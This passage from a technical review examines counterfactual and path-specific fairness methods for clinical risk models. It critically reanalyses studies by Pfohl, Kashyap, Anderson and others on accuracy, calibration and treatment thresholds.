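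To estimate U, Pfohl and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a set of neural networks that compress data into a smaller set of numbers and then reconstruct it. The encoder takes a patient's 368,117 yes-or-no entries and the sensitive attribute, A, and returns a probability distribution over 128 numbers, u. One decoder reconstructs the record from u and A, and another uses them to predict the outcome. Training adjusts the networks to reconstruct the record and predict the outcome accurately. It also pushes u toward a standard normal distribution and toward the same distribution in every group, since U is assumed to be independent of A in the causal model.

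A counterfactual outcome then takes three steps, which correspond to abduction, action and prediction:

1. Encode the patient's record with the actual race and draw one value of u.
2. Keep u and change the race.
3. Use the outcome decoder to compute the new risk, and draw a long stay or a short one with that probability.

The fair predictor takes u and A as inputs, not the record, so a counterfactual patient is in effect the same 128 numbers in u with a different value of A. The predictor never uses the counterfactual diagnoses and prescriptions that the other decoder could produce, and the experiment doesn't test whether a doctor would find them plausible.

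This is a strong simplification for sex. Some of the women were presumably in hospital to give birth, and it is unclear what u should preserve when the model changes such a patient's sex to male. Race has a similar problem because one of its six categories is "Unknown". The model generates counterfactual patients in this category, even though it only indicates that a patient's race is missing from the records.

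### A loss with three parts

Pfohl and colleagues trained the fair predictor to minimize the sum of three terms:

- the prediction error for the actual patient
- λ_CF × the prediction error for the counterfactual patients, measured against their generated outcomes
- λ_CLP × the squared gap in log-odds between the actual and the counterfactual patient, counted only where their outcomes match

The log-odds, or logit, of a risk p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Counterfactual logit pairing (CLP) is a technique from text classification. λ_CF is the counterfactual weight and λ_CLP is the fairness weight. With six race categories, each patient has five counterfactual versions, and the loss adds up the terms for all five.

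Working in log-odds makes the penalty sensitive to small gaps between small risks. A gap between 20% and 15% has a squared difference of 0.12. A gap between 2% and 1.5% has one of 0.09, although it is only a tenth as large in percentage points. (In practice, the researchers applied the penalty to the network's two raw outputs, which behave similarly.)

The exception for patients whose outcomes differ does not work as intended, because the generator draws counterfactual outcomes at random. For example, if patients with the same u have a 24% risk of a long stay as men and a 16% risk as women, their actual and counterfactual outcomes match in 0.24 × 0.16 + 0.76 × 0.84, or 68%, of pairs. If sex made no difference and both risks were 20%, the outcomes would also match in 68% of pairs. The exception therefore drops about a third of the pairs almost at random, instead of picking out the patients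 for whom sex matters.

For nearly every u, some pairs do match, so the penalty can reach zero only if the predictor ignores A and relies on u alone. Such a predictor satisfies the original form of counterfactual fairness within the learned model. The penalty used for the results below was therefore meant to enforce individual equalized counterfactual odds, but it comes close to enforcing the original criterion. Training also pushed u toward the same distribution in every group, so a strong penalty moves predictions toward demographic parity, a criterion that Pfohl and colleagues reject for most clinical prediction.

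### Results for race

The researchers trained on 80% of the patients, chose settings on another 10%, and tested on the last 10%. They compared the fair predictors with the ordinary network, which takes the whole record and every sensitive attribute as input.

| Fairness weight | Long stay: AUROC | Long stay: AUPRC | Long stay: Brier | Death: AUROC | Death: AUPRC | Death: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
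| Ordinary network | 0.851 | 0.582 | 0.115 | 0.893 | 0.267 | 0.0206 |
| 0 | 0.843 | 0.560 | 0.120 | 0.859 | 0.193 | 0.0254 |
| 0.01 | 0.844 | 0.564 | 0.117 | 0.856 | 0.192 | 0.0250 |
| 0.1 | 0.844 | 0.563 | 0.117 | 0.820 | 0.186 | 0.0253 |
| 1 | 0.845 | 0.563 | 0.117 | 0.800 | 0.197 | 0.0228 |
| 10 | 0.843 | 0.563 | 0.120 | 0.800 | 0.194 | 0.0241 |

For long stays, increasing fairness seems to reduce accuracy very little. Raising the fairness weight from 0 to 10 reduced the average squared gap by a factor of nearly 1,000 and left the AUROC at 0.843. The fair predictors did worse than the ordinary network even with no penalty. With the strongest penalty, their improvement in Brier score over a constant prediction was about 11% smaller than the ordinary network's.

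Without the penalty, the predictor estimated a higher risk of a long stay, on average, for Black patients than for their counterfactual versions in any other group, even when the outcome was the same. It also estimated a higher risk for patients from every other group when the generator changed their group to Black. Modest fairness weights greatly reduced these gaps.

For deaths, the AUROC fell by 0.093 at the strongest penalty and the AUPRC by more than a quarter. But more than a third of the drop in AUROC, and all of the drop in AUPRC, was already present at a fairness weight of zero, so the penalty did not cause that part of the loss.

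The figures for each group show that accuracy also fell within racial groups. The last column gives the approximate number of deaths among the test patients, assuming they died at the same rate as the whole cohort.

| Group | Long stay: ordinary | Long stay: weight 10 | Death: ordinary | Death: weight 0 | Death: weight 10 | Deaths in test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.860 | 0.851 | 0.900 | 0.848 | 0.813 | 44 |
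| Black | 0.838 | 0.823 | 0.899 | 0.878 | 0.890 | 10 |
| Hispanic | 0.862 | 0.854 | 0.913 | 0.871 | 0.831 | 42 |
| Other | 0.824 | 0.827 | 0.932 | 0.849 | 0.844 | 24 |
| Unknown | 0.900 | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.947 | 0.898 | 26 |
| White | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.869 | 0.840 | 0.768 | 148 |

Among white patients, the AUROC for deaths fell from 0.869 to 0.768. If race changed everybody's risk by a similar amount, removing its effect would not change how patients rank within each group. So either the assumed effect of race varies widely between white patients, or the penalty removed information unrelated to race. The second explanation is more plausible, because a network can shrink the gaps between races by making all its predictions more alike.

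For long stays, Black patients had the largest loss, 0.015, but that estimate comes from about 520 people, too few to distinguish it from the 0.010 loss among white patients. Black patients' results for deaths depend on about ten people, so the apparent recovery from 0.878 to 0.890 means very little.

Of the patients whose race was unknown, 7.2% died, three times the average rate. Perhaps staff had less chance to ask about race when patients arrived close to death. If so, missing race would help predict how ill a patient is, and a penalty that treats it as a racial difference would discard that information.

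### Results for sex and age

The results for sex and age are in the appendix. The table shows the AUROC, with the Brier score in parentheses.

| Attribute and outcome | Ordinary network | Weight 0 | Weight 1 | Weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, long stay | 0.851 (0.115) | 0.840 (0.118) | 0.839 (0.118) | 0.835 (0.134) |
| Sex, death | 0.893 (0.0206) | 0.879 (0.0207) | 0.872 (0.0209) | 0.760 (0.0241) |
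| Age, long stay | 0.851 (0.115) | 0.822 (0.125) | 0.836 (0.119) | 0.835 (0.121) |
| Age, death | 0.893 (0.0206) | 0.869 (0.0240) | 0.822 (0.0225) | 0.810 (0.0243) |

For predictions of death with sex as the sensitive attribute, a fairness weight of 1 reduced the average squared gap about 10,000-fold, to 0.000003, and lowered the AUROC by only 0.007 compared with no penalty. Raising the weight to 10 shrank the gap further, but the gap was already negligible, so a hospital would have no reason to accept the additional 0.112 drop in AUROC. The AUPRC also fell, from 0.203 to 0.077. The AUROC fell for both sexes, from 0.907 to 0.788 among women and from 0.829 to 0.725 among men.

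The ordinary network and the fair predictors were both less accurate for older patients. In predicting long stays, the ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.885 for patients aged 18 to 29 and 0.817 for those 65 and over. With age as the sensitive attribute and the strongest penalty, the fair predictor had AUROCs of 0.870 and 0.807 for the same groups.

In the youngest group, the AUROC for deaths went from 0.807 with no penalty to 0.642, 0.675, 0.629 and 0.836 as the fairness weight increased. Only 0.7% of these patients died, or about eleven in the test set, so a few deaths can change the AUROC a lot. The whole test set contained roughly 300 deaths, enough to establish a fall from 0.893 to 0.800 but not most of the smaller differences. Pfohl and colleagues report no confidence intervals.

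### Where the lost accuracy went

The ordinary network and the fair predictors differ in much more than the penalty.

The fair predictor takes only 128 numbers as input, while the ordinary network takes the whole record. The autoencoder that produces those numbers was trained partly to reconstruct hundreds of thousands of entries, and most of those entries have little to do with who dies. The researchers also drew u only once per patient, even in testing, so each prediction includes some random noise. FairLearning, the original algorithm, averages over many draws.

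One row of the results nearly isolates this drop in accuracy. In the experiment on age and death, the predictor with a fairness weight of 0 also had a counterfactual weight of 0, so it trained only on actual patients and their real outcomes. Its AUROC was 0.869, compared with 0.893 for the ordinary network, and its AUPRC was 0.203, compared with 0.267. The AUPRC was nearly a quarter lower even without a fairness term in the loss.

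The corresponding row for race is harder to interpret. Its counterfactual weight was 10, and every patient had five counterfactual versions, so generated outcomes together counted fifty times as much as real ones. The predictor was therefore mostly learning to reproduce the autoencoder's outcomes. The counterfactual weight also changed from row to row (for race and death it was 10, 1, 0, 0 and 0.1), so the column does not show the effect of the fairness weight alone.

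The weights varied because of how Pfohl and colleagues selected models. For each fairness weight, they tried several counterfactual weights and learning rates and kept the model with the smallest gap on the validation patients. They ignored accuracy in this choice, although they had chosen the ordinary network for its low prediction error. Their rule would select a model that gives everybody the same risk, because such a model has no gap. This may well explain some of the worst results, such as the 0.760 for sex and death. A hospital could probably get more accuracy at nearly the same fairness by setting a maximum gap and choosing the most accurate model below it.

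The theoretical formula for the loss gives a rough check on the experiment's results. Long stays are 7.8 percentage points more common among men than among women. If sex changed every patient's risk by that amount, removing its effect would raise the Brier score by about 0.0015. The actual increase was 0.003 at a fairness weight of 1 and 0.019 at a weight of 10. The effect of sex surely varies between patients, which would raise the theoretical figure, but probably not to 0.019.

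Rare outcomes make all of this harder. The autoencoder had about 2,400 deaths to learn from, compared with about 21,000 long stays. The rule about matching outcomes also means that the penalty applies almost entirely to survivors. If the generator gives a patient who died a counterfactual risk of 10%, it draws a matching death only one time in ten.

### Calibration

Pfohl and colleagues published neither calibration curves nor a comparison of expected and observed numbers of deaths or long stays. They describe the ordinary network as having "worse calibration" for men, but their evidence is the Brier score, which was 0.136 for men and 0.099 for women. Most of that difference comes from men and women having different outcome rates. A constant prediction would score 0.185 for men and 0.139 for women, so the network improved on it by 26% for men and 29% for women.

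The Brier scores suggest that some fair predictors were badly calibrated. In the experiment on sex and long stays, raising the fairness weight from 1 to 10 barely changed how well the model ranked patients (0.839 to 0.835) but raised the Brier score from 0.118 to 0.134. Since the ranking was almost as good, the higher Brier score probably reflects less accurate probabilities.

For deaths, predicting the average risk for every patient would score about 0.0225, or up to about 0.025 if the test set contained unusually many deaths. With race as the sensitive attribute, the fair predictors scored between 0.0228 and 0.0254. By this measure they were hardly better than a constant prediction and possibly worse, although they still ranked patients reasonably well. A calibrated model should on average do at least as well as the constant, so a doctor probably could not have relied on the predicted risks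 as stated. Recalibration might have corrected much of this problem, but the researchers did not try it.

### Fairness inside the learned model

The same autoencoder generated the counterfactual patients for training, for choosing between models and for the final test. A small gap therefore shows that the predictor learned to ignore the attribute given u, but not that u is what would have stayed the same if the patient had belonged to another group.

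Suppose the encoder attributes part of the effect of race to frailty because Black patients in the data have more emergency visits. The predictor can then use that part while the measured gap stays at zero. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor that passes their test may still be unfair, and they do not claim identification, even under the assumptions used in earlier work on such autoencoders. They planned simulations and sensitivity analyses to find out how much this matters.

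The accuracy results are therefore more reliable than the fairness results. The researchers measured accuracy on real outcomes, though the design probably exaggerates how much fairness reduces it. They measured fairness only against the model's own assumptions, and those figures could be far too favourable. The data come from one hospital system, and the researchers split the patients at random, so the experiment doesn't show how the predictors would perform elsewhere or in later years.

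### Re-runs and successors

*A Counterfactual Fair Model for Longitudinal Electronic Health Records via Deconfounder* (Liu, Li and Yu, 2023) includes the Stanford method in a comparison on different data, from an American surgical registry with 96,441 hip replacements and 156,292 knee replacements. The models predicted long stays and readmissions. The table compares the Stanford method with a transformer, a common type of neural network, that had no fairness constraint.

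| Operation and outcome | Transformer: AUROC | Stanford method: AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Hip, long stay | 0.724 | 0.713 |
| Hip, readmission | 0.637 | 0.625 |
| Knee, long stay | 0.689 | 0.677 |
| Knee, readmission | 0.661 | 0.632 |

The losses for long stays, about 0.011, are close to the 0.008 at Stanford. As in the original experiment, the comparison mixes the loss from fairness with the loss from switching to an autoencoder. The AUROCs for the Stanford method are identical whether race or sex is the sensitive attribute, which is unexpected for separately trained predictors.

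Liu and colleagues measured unfairness as the difference in AUROC between two groups, not as the counterfactual gap. This difference was tiny to begin with. For long stays after hip replacement, the Stanford method reduced the difference between white and non-white patients from 0.0015 to 0.0014. Their study replicates the loss in accuracy but provides no evidence about counterfactual fairness.

The Stanford researchers' method estimates hidden causes for each hospital visit, then trains a predictor on both the actual record and a copy with the race or sex label switched. It matched or beat the transformer in nine of ten comparisons, which the researchers attribute to a better model of the hidden causes. But the switched copy keeps the patient's diagnoses, estimated hidden causes and outcome, so the training discourages only the direct effect of the label. The model of hidden causes was also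 trained on the test patients' records, though not their outcomes, which may have helped the method.

A newer approach adjusts a trained model's internal activations instead of retraining it. In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) tested this on the data behind UTICalc, the calculator for urinary tract infection in young children, with race as the sensitive attribute. They ran a general-purpose model for tabular data on each child's record and on a counterfactual record, and computed the average difference in one layer's activations. They then shifted that layer's activations along this average difference to reduce the effect of race.

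The loss of accuracy depended on how Anderson and colleagues made the counterfactual records. When they switched only the race field, steering reduced the mean counterfactual gap by 15.4 percentage points, and the share of correct predictions fell by 5.5 points. When a small language model also changed other parts of the record that it predicted race would affect, the gap fell by only 2.1 points and no yes-or-no prediction changed. The two reductions are hard to compare because they were measured on different sets of counterfactual records. Anderson and colleagues gave the language model no causal rules and discarded 32% of its records for contradicting a causal graph that another program had estimated from the same data, which left 271 children. They report neither the AUROC nor calibration after steering. Most of the reduction was in the direct effect of race.

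Other researchers have aimed for less than full counterfactual fairness. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing clinical risk models, does not enforce it, on the grounds that the causal graph behind health records is rarely known. It instead runs a simpler check on synthetic data, where the developers know which columns stand in for group membership, and moves the values in those columns toward another group's average. Pfohl himself later worked on penalties for differences between groups, which do not require counterfactual patients. Kashyap and colleagues kept the causal approach but let the user choose which effects to remove, and tested their path-specific method in four clinical case studies.

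## Later measurements on heart attack, lupus, diabetes and schizophrenia

Kashyap and colleagues used the records of about 5.3 million patients at an academic medical centre in New York and Medicaid insurance claims for 25 million people in 11 American states. They designed each model to reduce some of the direct, indirect and spurious effects of sex or race on the prediction. None of the models enforces counterfactual fairness in its original form.

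| Outcome | Patients | Attribute | Known problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | People with ischaemic heart disease | Sex | Doctors diagnose women late or not at all, because their symptoms often differ |
| Lupus | People with a symptom of lupus or a drug for it | Sex | Doctors are less likely to diagnose men who have the same symptoms |
| Type 2 diabetes | People at risk, such as overweight adults over 35 | Race | Several simple risk scores underestimate Black patients' risk |
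| Schizophrenia | People with a diagnosis of psychosis | Race | Doctors diagnose it too often in Black patients |

Everyone in these groups already has warning signs, so the models cannot score well just by finding the obvious risk factors.

The first three tasks use the New York records and a foundation model, a large network trained on unlabelled data and reused for many purposes. This one was trained to predict the next entry in a patient's record, and it summarizes each history as 768 numbers. A logistic regression estimates risk from those numbers, demographic data and a measure of healthcare use. For schizophrenia, the researchers trained a separate network on 1,570 features from the Medicaid claims.

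### Confounders and mediators in a health record

Kashyap and colleagues treat the clinical record as one block of mediators, which for three tasks is the 768 numbers. The confounders are healthcare use and whichever of race and sex is not the sensitive attribute, and the same scheme works for any disease.

In the New York records, healthcare use is the number of days per year on which a patient had a visit, diagnosis or procedure. The Medicaid claims allow ten counts for settings such as outpatient clinics and hospital wards. Healthcare use is treated as a confounder because it is a proxy for access to care and trust in doctors.

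As discussed earlier, race could affect how often people see a doctor. This definition adds a second difficulty, because heart disease leads to visits, diagnoses and procedures. If being male raises the risk of heart disease, then sex affects healthcare use, which makes healthcare use a mediator. The confounders listed for the four tasks also omit age. If the men and women with heart disease differ in age, the estimates will attribute some of the effect of age to sex.

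### Estimating effects through hundreds of mediators

The researchers estimated the effects with a doubly robust method. It combines a model of which group a patient belongs to with a model of the outcome, and it gives the right answer if either model is correct. Both models are hard to fit when there are hundreds of mediators.

Kashyap and colleagues therefore tested the method on simulated patients. They used a small neural network for each arrow in the causal graph, which let them calculate the true effects. The estimates of direct and indirect effects were very inaccurate with 500 or more mediators. In one simulation with 750 mediators and 10,000 patients, the average error was 79% for the direct effect and 124% for the indirect effect.

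To fix this, the researchers reduced the number of mediators before estimating anything. They tried keeping those that differed most between the groups, keeping those that best predicted the outcome, and compressing all of them with an autoencoder. The best method shuffled one mediator at a time and kept the fifth whose shuffling most worsened the outcome predictions. The table shows the average errors with 100,000 patients.

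| Mediators | Direct effect: all kept | Direct effect: top fifth | Indirect effect: all kept | Indirect effect: top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 32% | 11% | 53% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 4% | 33% | 18% |
| 1,250 | 10% | 32% | 30% | 93% |
| 1,500 | 9% | 10% | 31% | 14% |
| 1,750 | 26% | 7% | 51% | 12% |

With 1,250 mediators, the remedy tripled both errors. The error in the indirect effect was larger with more patients, rising from 65% with 10,000 to 93% with 100,000. The selection had probably discarded mediators that carried much of the effect. A hospital could not detect this in its own data because it would not know the true effects. The simulated patients also fit the assumed causal graph exactly, so the test did not cover hidden causes or wrongly sorted variables.

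### Heart attack

Kashyap and colleagues compared several ways of making a model fairer:

- leaving out sex and race
- adding a penalty to the training loss for the direct, indirect or spurious effect, or for all three
- "causally fair resampling", which fits the model under a limit on the chosen effect and then averages over the attribute and the mediators
- dropping the features that differ most between the groups
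- "greedy" selection, which weighs how well each feature predicts the outcome against how much it differs between the groups

They measured the effects on yes-or-no predictions, using a threshold that balances sensitivity (the share of true cases flagged) against specificity (the share of non-cases left unflagged). The table gives the effects in percentage points. A positive direct effect means being male raises the chance of a flag.

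| Model | AUROC | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.812 | 7.3 | 15.3 |
| Sex and race left out | 0.814 | 5.8 | 14.9 |
| Causally fair resampling | 0.809 | 0.7 | 11.1 |
| Greedy selection | 0.757 | −0.5 | 7.4 |
| Most sex-related features dropped | 0.695 | −0.6 | 2.7 |
| Penalty on the direct effect | 0.674 | −2.8 | 0.5 |
| Penalty on all effects | 0.663 | −3.2 | 2.9 |

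Resampling removed the direct effect with almost no loss in AUROC. Cutting the indirect effect to 2.7 points lowered the AUROC to 0.695, a loss of 38% of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing.

A smaller loss may be possible. All four penalties produced AUROCs between 0.663 and 0.674, whichever effect they targeted. Even penalizing the spurious effect, which was only half a point to begin with, lowered the AUROC to 0.673. Most of that loss therefore probably came from how the researchers trained these models. An equalized-odds penalty lowered the AUROC further, to 0.479, although a good model can satisfy equalized odds with little loss of accuracy.

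### Diabetes

For diabetes, the model with causally fair resampling was the most accurate. It had an AUROC of 0.743, a direct effect of 2.0 points and an indirect effect of 4.1 points. Penalizing all three effects made the direct and indirect effects indistinguishable from zero and lowered the AUROC to 0.689.

The ordinary model had an AUROC of only 0.723. A constraint should not make a well-trained model more accurate on the same kind of data, so this baseline was probably weak. Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025) used data from the same hospital, with the same disease definitions and type of foundation model, in *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, so their results can help check whether it was.

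| Outcome | Ordinary model, Kashyap and colleagues | Same type of model, Jeanselme and colleagues | Best foundation model, Jeanselme and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.812 | 0.820 | 0.845 |
| Diabetes | 0.723 | 0.747 | 0.809 |
| Lupus | 0.625 | 0.738 | 0.750 |

For diabetes, choosing the best of the six foundation models that Jeanselme and colleagues tested would have raised the AUROC by 0.062, slightly more than the 0.054 gap between the fairest and the most accurate model above. They report that race is missing for 62% of this hospital's patients, so any estimate of its effect is based on a minority of the records.

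The direction of the indirect effect of race is also unclear. In their appendix, Kashyap and colleagues define indirect effects in reverse, as Plečko and Bareinboim do. Under that definition, the ordinary model's indirect effect of 5.9 points means that having a white patient's record raises the chance of a flag, which is how they interpret it. But their tables add the indirect effect to the direct effect of 3.3 points to get a total of 9.2, which is correct only if they measured both effects forwards. In that case, having a Black patient's record raises the chance. If they measured the indirect effect in reverse, the total effect of being Black is 3.3 − 5.9, or −2.6 points.

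The forward reading is more likely, because the resampled model's predictions are higher for Black patients than for white ones. If it is correct, removing the effect would result in fewer Black patients being flagged, even though the stated worry was that risk scores underestimate their risk.

### Lupus

Leaving out sex and race gave the best AUROC for lupus, 0.726, compared with 0.625 for the ordinary model. It also appeared to increase the direct effect of being female, which raised the chance of a flag by 8.9 points instead of 3.8. Dropping the features most related to sex reduced the direct effect to 0.9 points and gave an AUROC of 0.680. These AUROCs are imprecise because lupus is rare. The 95% confidence interval for the best one runs from 0.662 to 0.794.

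The direct effect of 8.9 points cannot be right. If a model does not take sex as an input, sex can affect the prediction only through the record, so the direct effect is exactly zero.

The likely cause is how the researchers dealt with having too many mediators. The model uses all 768 numbers, but they estimated its effects using only the most important ones, so any influence of sex through the discarded numbers looks like a direct effect. The same error appears for heart attack, where the model without sex has an estimated direct effect of 5.8 points, and for diabetes, where the model without race has one of 4.7 points. Much of the ordinary heart-attack model's estimated direct effect of 7.3 points may therefore be indirect.

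The total effect is safer because estimating it does not require separating the mediators from the other variables. For heart attack, resampling reduced the total effect of sex from 22.6 to 11.4 points and the AUROC by only 0.003.

### Schizophrenia

Only the schizophrenia estimates pass the test. When the researchers left out race and sex, the direct effect was 1.4 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

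| Model | AUROC | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.759 | 12.0 | 1.5 | −6.9 |
| Race and sex left out | 0.756 | 1.4 | 3.7 | −6.6 |
| Greedy selection | 0.758 | −0.4 | 4.0 | −6.3 |
| Most race-related features dropped | 0.698 | 0.7 | 1.5 | −4.2 |
| Penalty on the indirect effect | 0.755 | 17.7 | 2.5 | −5.1 |
| Penalty on the spurious effect | 0.755 | 19.4 | 1.5 | −5.4 |

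The ordinary model was 12 points more likely to flag a patient because the patient was recorded as Black. Greedy selection removed this effect and lowered the AUROC by 0.001. Leaving out race and sex did nearly as well, and any hospital could do that without a causal model. The spurious effect was harder to reduce. It shrank only to −4.2 points, and the AUROC dropped to 0.698.

Penalizing only the indirect effect or only the spurious effect increased the direct effect by about half. A hospital that penalizes only one effect therefore needs to check the others.

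An unchanged AUROC is only partly reassuring here, because it measures agreement with diagnoses that doctors give too readily to Black patients. Changing the outcome a model predicts can matter more than changing its method. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025), a review, reports that replacing cost with an index of both health and cost reduced racial bias by 84% in the cost-predicting algorithm mentioned earlier, with the same inputs and type of model.

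### Calibration

The appendices to the study by Kashyap and colleagues include a column headed "Calibration", but nothing explains what it measures.

| Outcome | Ordinary model | Causally fair resampling | Fair representation (AUROC near 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.387 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Lupus | 0.253 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Diabetes | 0.388 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.065 | 0.066 | 0.071 |

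The numbers are probably Brier scores. Jeanselme and colleagues report Brier scores of 0.011, 0.001 and 0.017 for the first three outcomes with the same type of foundation model, and expected calibration errors of 0.002 or less.

If so, the ordinary models for the first three diseases gave risks that were far too high. Only about 1% of patients with heart disease go on to have a heart attack, so telling every one of them that their risk was 62% would score about 0.38. If the column shows expected calibration error instead, the heart-attack predictions were off by 39 percentage points on average, which is no better. Recalibration could correct this, but doctors could not use the risks without it.

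Only the schizophrenia model gave reasonable probabilities to begin with. Its score stayed at 0.065 after greedy selection removed the direct effect. Dropping the most race-related features raised the score to 0.068, about halfway to 0.071, the score of a model that hardly distinguishes between patients. Kashyap and colleagues do not report calibration within each sex or racial group, where fairness constraints should in theory do the most damage.

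### Do the models amplify unfairness?

Kashyap and colleagues compared the effect of sex or race on the recorded outcome with its effect on the model's yes-or-no predictions. They conclude that models trained without fairness constraints make direct effects worse, by a factor of between 2.4 for diabetes and 24 for heart attack.

The figure of 24 is 0.073 divided by 0.003. The smaller number has a confidence interval from −0.003 to 0.004, so the true effect in the data could be zero or negative, and the ratio means very little. The larger number is also doubtful, because a model without sex as an input had an estimated direct effect of 0.058.

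The comparison also mixes two scales. When a disease is rare, a threshold that balances sensitivity and specificity flags many more people than will get it. If the scores of patients with and without the outcome follow normal curves of equal width, a balanced threshold at an AUROC of 0.812 flags 73% of patients who will have a heart attack and 27% of those who won't. About 27% of all patients are therefore flagged, although only 1.1% will have a heart attack.

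The next table makes the same calculation for all four diseases. The outcome rates are estimates that assume the calibration column shows Brier scores.

| Outcome | Estimated outcome rate | Estimated share flagged | Flags per actual case | Reported growth of direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 1.1% | 27% | 25 | 24-fold |
| Lupus | 0.1% | 41% | about 400 | 19-fold |
| Diabetes | 1.7% | 34% | 20 | 2.4-fold |
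| Schizophrenia | 7.7% | 34% | 4.4 | 6.7-fold |

For heart attack, the change of scale could account for the whole 24-fold increase. Assuming equal numbers of men and women, the total effect of 1.1 percentage points in the data means that about 0.6% of women and 1.7% of men have a heart attack, so the men's rate is about three times the women's. The total effect of 22.6 points in the model means that it flags about 16% of women and 38% of men. That is only 2.4 times as many men, so the relative difference between the sexes is smaller in the model than in the data.

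Schizophrenia is the only disease for which the direct effect grew more than the change of scale would suggest. But the effect in the data could be as large as 3.1 points, which would make the growth less than fourfold. A proper test for amplification could compare the outcomes with calibrated probabilities, or set the threshold so that the model flags as many people as have the disease.

If a hospital used these thresholds, the differences would still matter to patients, because many more men than women would be flagged for follow-up such as extra tests or preventive drugs. But that would not show that the model had magnified an unfairness in the data.

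### Other clinical studies from 2025 and 2026

Few other recent clinical studies enforce a causal criterion and also report the effect on accuracy. In one that does, Anderson and colleagues shifted the internal activations of a trained model for urinary tract infection in young children. When they switched only the race field, correct predictions fell by 5.5 percentage points (confidence interval 2.3 to 8.6).

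Anderson and colleagues also tried a shift learned from data on criminal defendants. On counterfactual records made by a language model, this shift reduced the counterfactual gap for the children by 8.8 points, compared with 2.1 for the shift learned from the children's own records. Neither shift changed any yes-or-no prediction. They think the network may represent race in a similar way across tasks. But they tested only one network on two datasets, and few of the children had usable counterfactual records from the language model. They measured the prediction model's initial AUROC of 0.809 on its training data, so it is probably too high.

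The table compares these results with the earlier Stanford experiment. Each change is relative to the same study's ordinary model.

| Study | Criterion enforced | Attribute | Outcome | Change in AUROC | Calibration reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfohl and colleagues | Individual equalized counterfactual odds, strongest penalty | Race | Long stay; death in hospital | −0.008; −0.093 | No, only Brier scores |
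| Kashyap and colleagues | Direct effect removed | Sex | Heart attack | −0.003 | Undefined measure |
| Kashyap and colleagues | Direct effect removed, indirect effect reduced to 2.7 points | Sex | Heart attack | −0.117 | Undefined measure |
| Kashyap and colleagues | Direct effect reduced to 0.9 points | Sex | Lupus | +0.055 | Undefined measure |
| Kashyap and colleagues | Direct and indirect effects removed | Race | Diabetes | −0.034 | Undefined measure |
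| Kashyap and colleagues | Direct effect removed | Race | Schizophrenia | −0.001 | Undefined measure |
| Anderson and colleagues | Counterfactual gap reduced by 15.4 points, only race field switched | Race | Urinary tract infection | Not reported (5.5 points fewer correct predictions) | No |

*Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* states that removing direct effects often reduces accuracy very little, while constraining indirect effects reduces it more because mediators carry predictive information. The heart-attack and schizophrenia results fit this pattern. The best explanation for the gain on lupus is that the ordinary model was weak. None of the rows shows how much accuracy is lost when the original criterion of counterfactual fairness is enforced with a trustworthy counterfactual patient.

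*Path-Specific Effects for Pulse-Oximetry Guided Decisions in Critical Care* (Zhang et al., 2025) measures causal effects without trying to remove them. It examines oximeters, clip-on devices that estimate blood oxygen and can be less accurate for patients with darker skin. In two large collections of intensive-care records, racial differences in oximeter readings had little effect on whether patients went on a ventilator. They had a larger effect on how long patients stayed on one, but its size differed between the two collections, so an effect measured elsewhere may not apply to a hospital's own patients.

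*FairLogue* (2026) is a toolkit for studying patients who belong to several groups at once, such as Black women. Kashyap and colleagues did not analyze these patients separately. *FairLogue* estimates how error rates would change if patients had a different combination of attributes but the same treatment and other recorded variables. The method resembles switching the labels on a record and has the same limitation.

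The choice of causal graph can also change the apparent trade-off between fairness and accuracy. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) compared a benchmark graph for heart-failure records with one that a search program inferred from the data. It calculated a ratio of fairness to predictive usefulness for each type of effect. With the benchmark graph, the ratio was positive for the indirect and spurious effects and negative for the direct effect. With the inferred graph, it was strongly negative for the spurious effect and close to zero for the other two. A hospital that used these ratios to decide which effect to remove could reach opposite decisions from the same records, depending on the graph.

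## Calibration, treatment thresholds and outcomes recorded under treatment

When Kashyap and colleagues turned predicted risks into yes-or-no predictions, they chose thresholds that balanced sensitivity against specificity, but doctors need a threshold that reflects how treatment affects patients. Under American heart guidelines, for example, doctors consider a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, when a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke reaches 7.5%. A fairness constraint can change the predicted risks of thousands of patients without changing anyone's care if no one crosses that threshold, but if it moves even a few patients below it, they can miss out on a useful drug.

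### From a risk to a treatment

Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who would otherwise have the outcome, and H the harm of treating one who would not. For a patient with risk p, treatment does more good than harm if pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which means that p must exceed

t = H/(H + B)

This is the treatment threshold, t, and it implies a ratio of harm to benefit, H/B = t/(1 − t). At a threshold of 7.5%, the benefit of treating one person who would have had a heart attack balances the harm of treating about 12 who would not. At UTICalc's threshold of 2%, the benefit of finding one infection balances the harm of 49 unnecessary catheters.

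Net benefit uses this exchange rate to score a model's decisions among n patients:

net benefit = (true positives)/n − (false positives)/n × t/(1 − t)

Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero. A net benefit of 0.016 is equivalent to finding 16 true cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms.

The threshold works as intended only if patients with a predicted risk of 7.5% have a real risk of 7.5%. If their real risk is 11%, doctors who follow the guideline are in effect withholding statins from everyone below 11%. Errors far from the threshold matter much less. Predicting a 30% risk when the true risk is 50% adds 0.04 to a patient's expected Brier score but doesn't change whether the patient gets a statin. Predicting 7% when the true risk is 9% adds only 0.0004, but it puts the patient below the threshold, so they don't get a statin.

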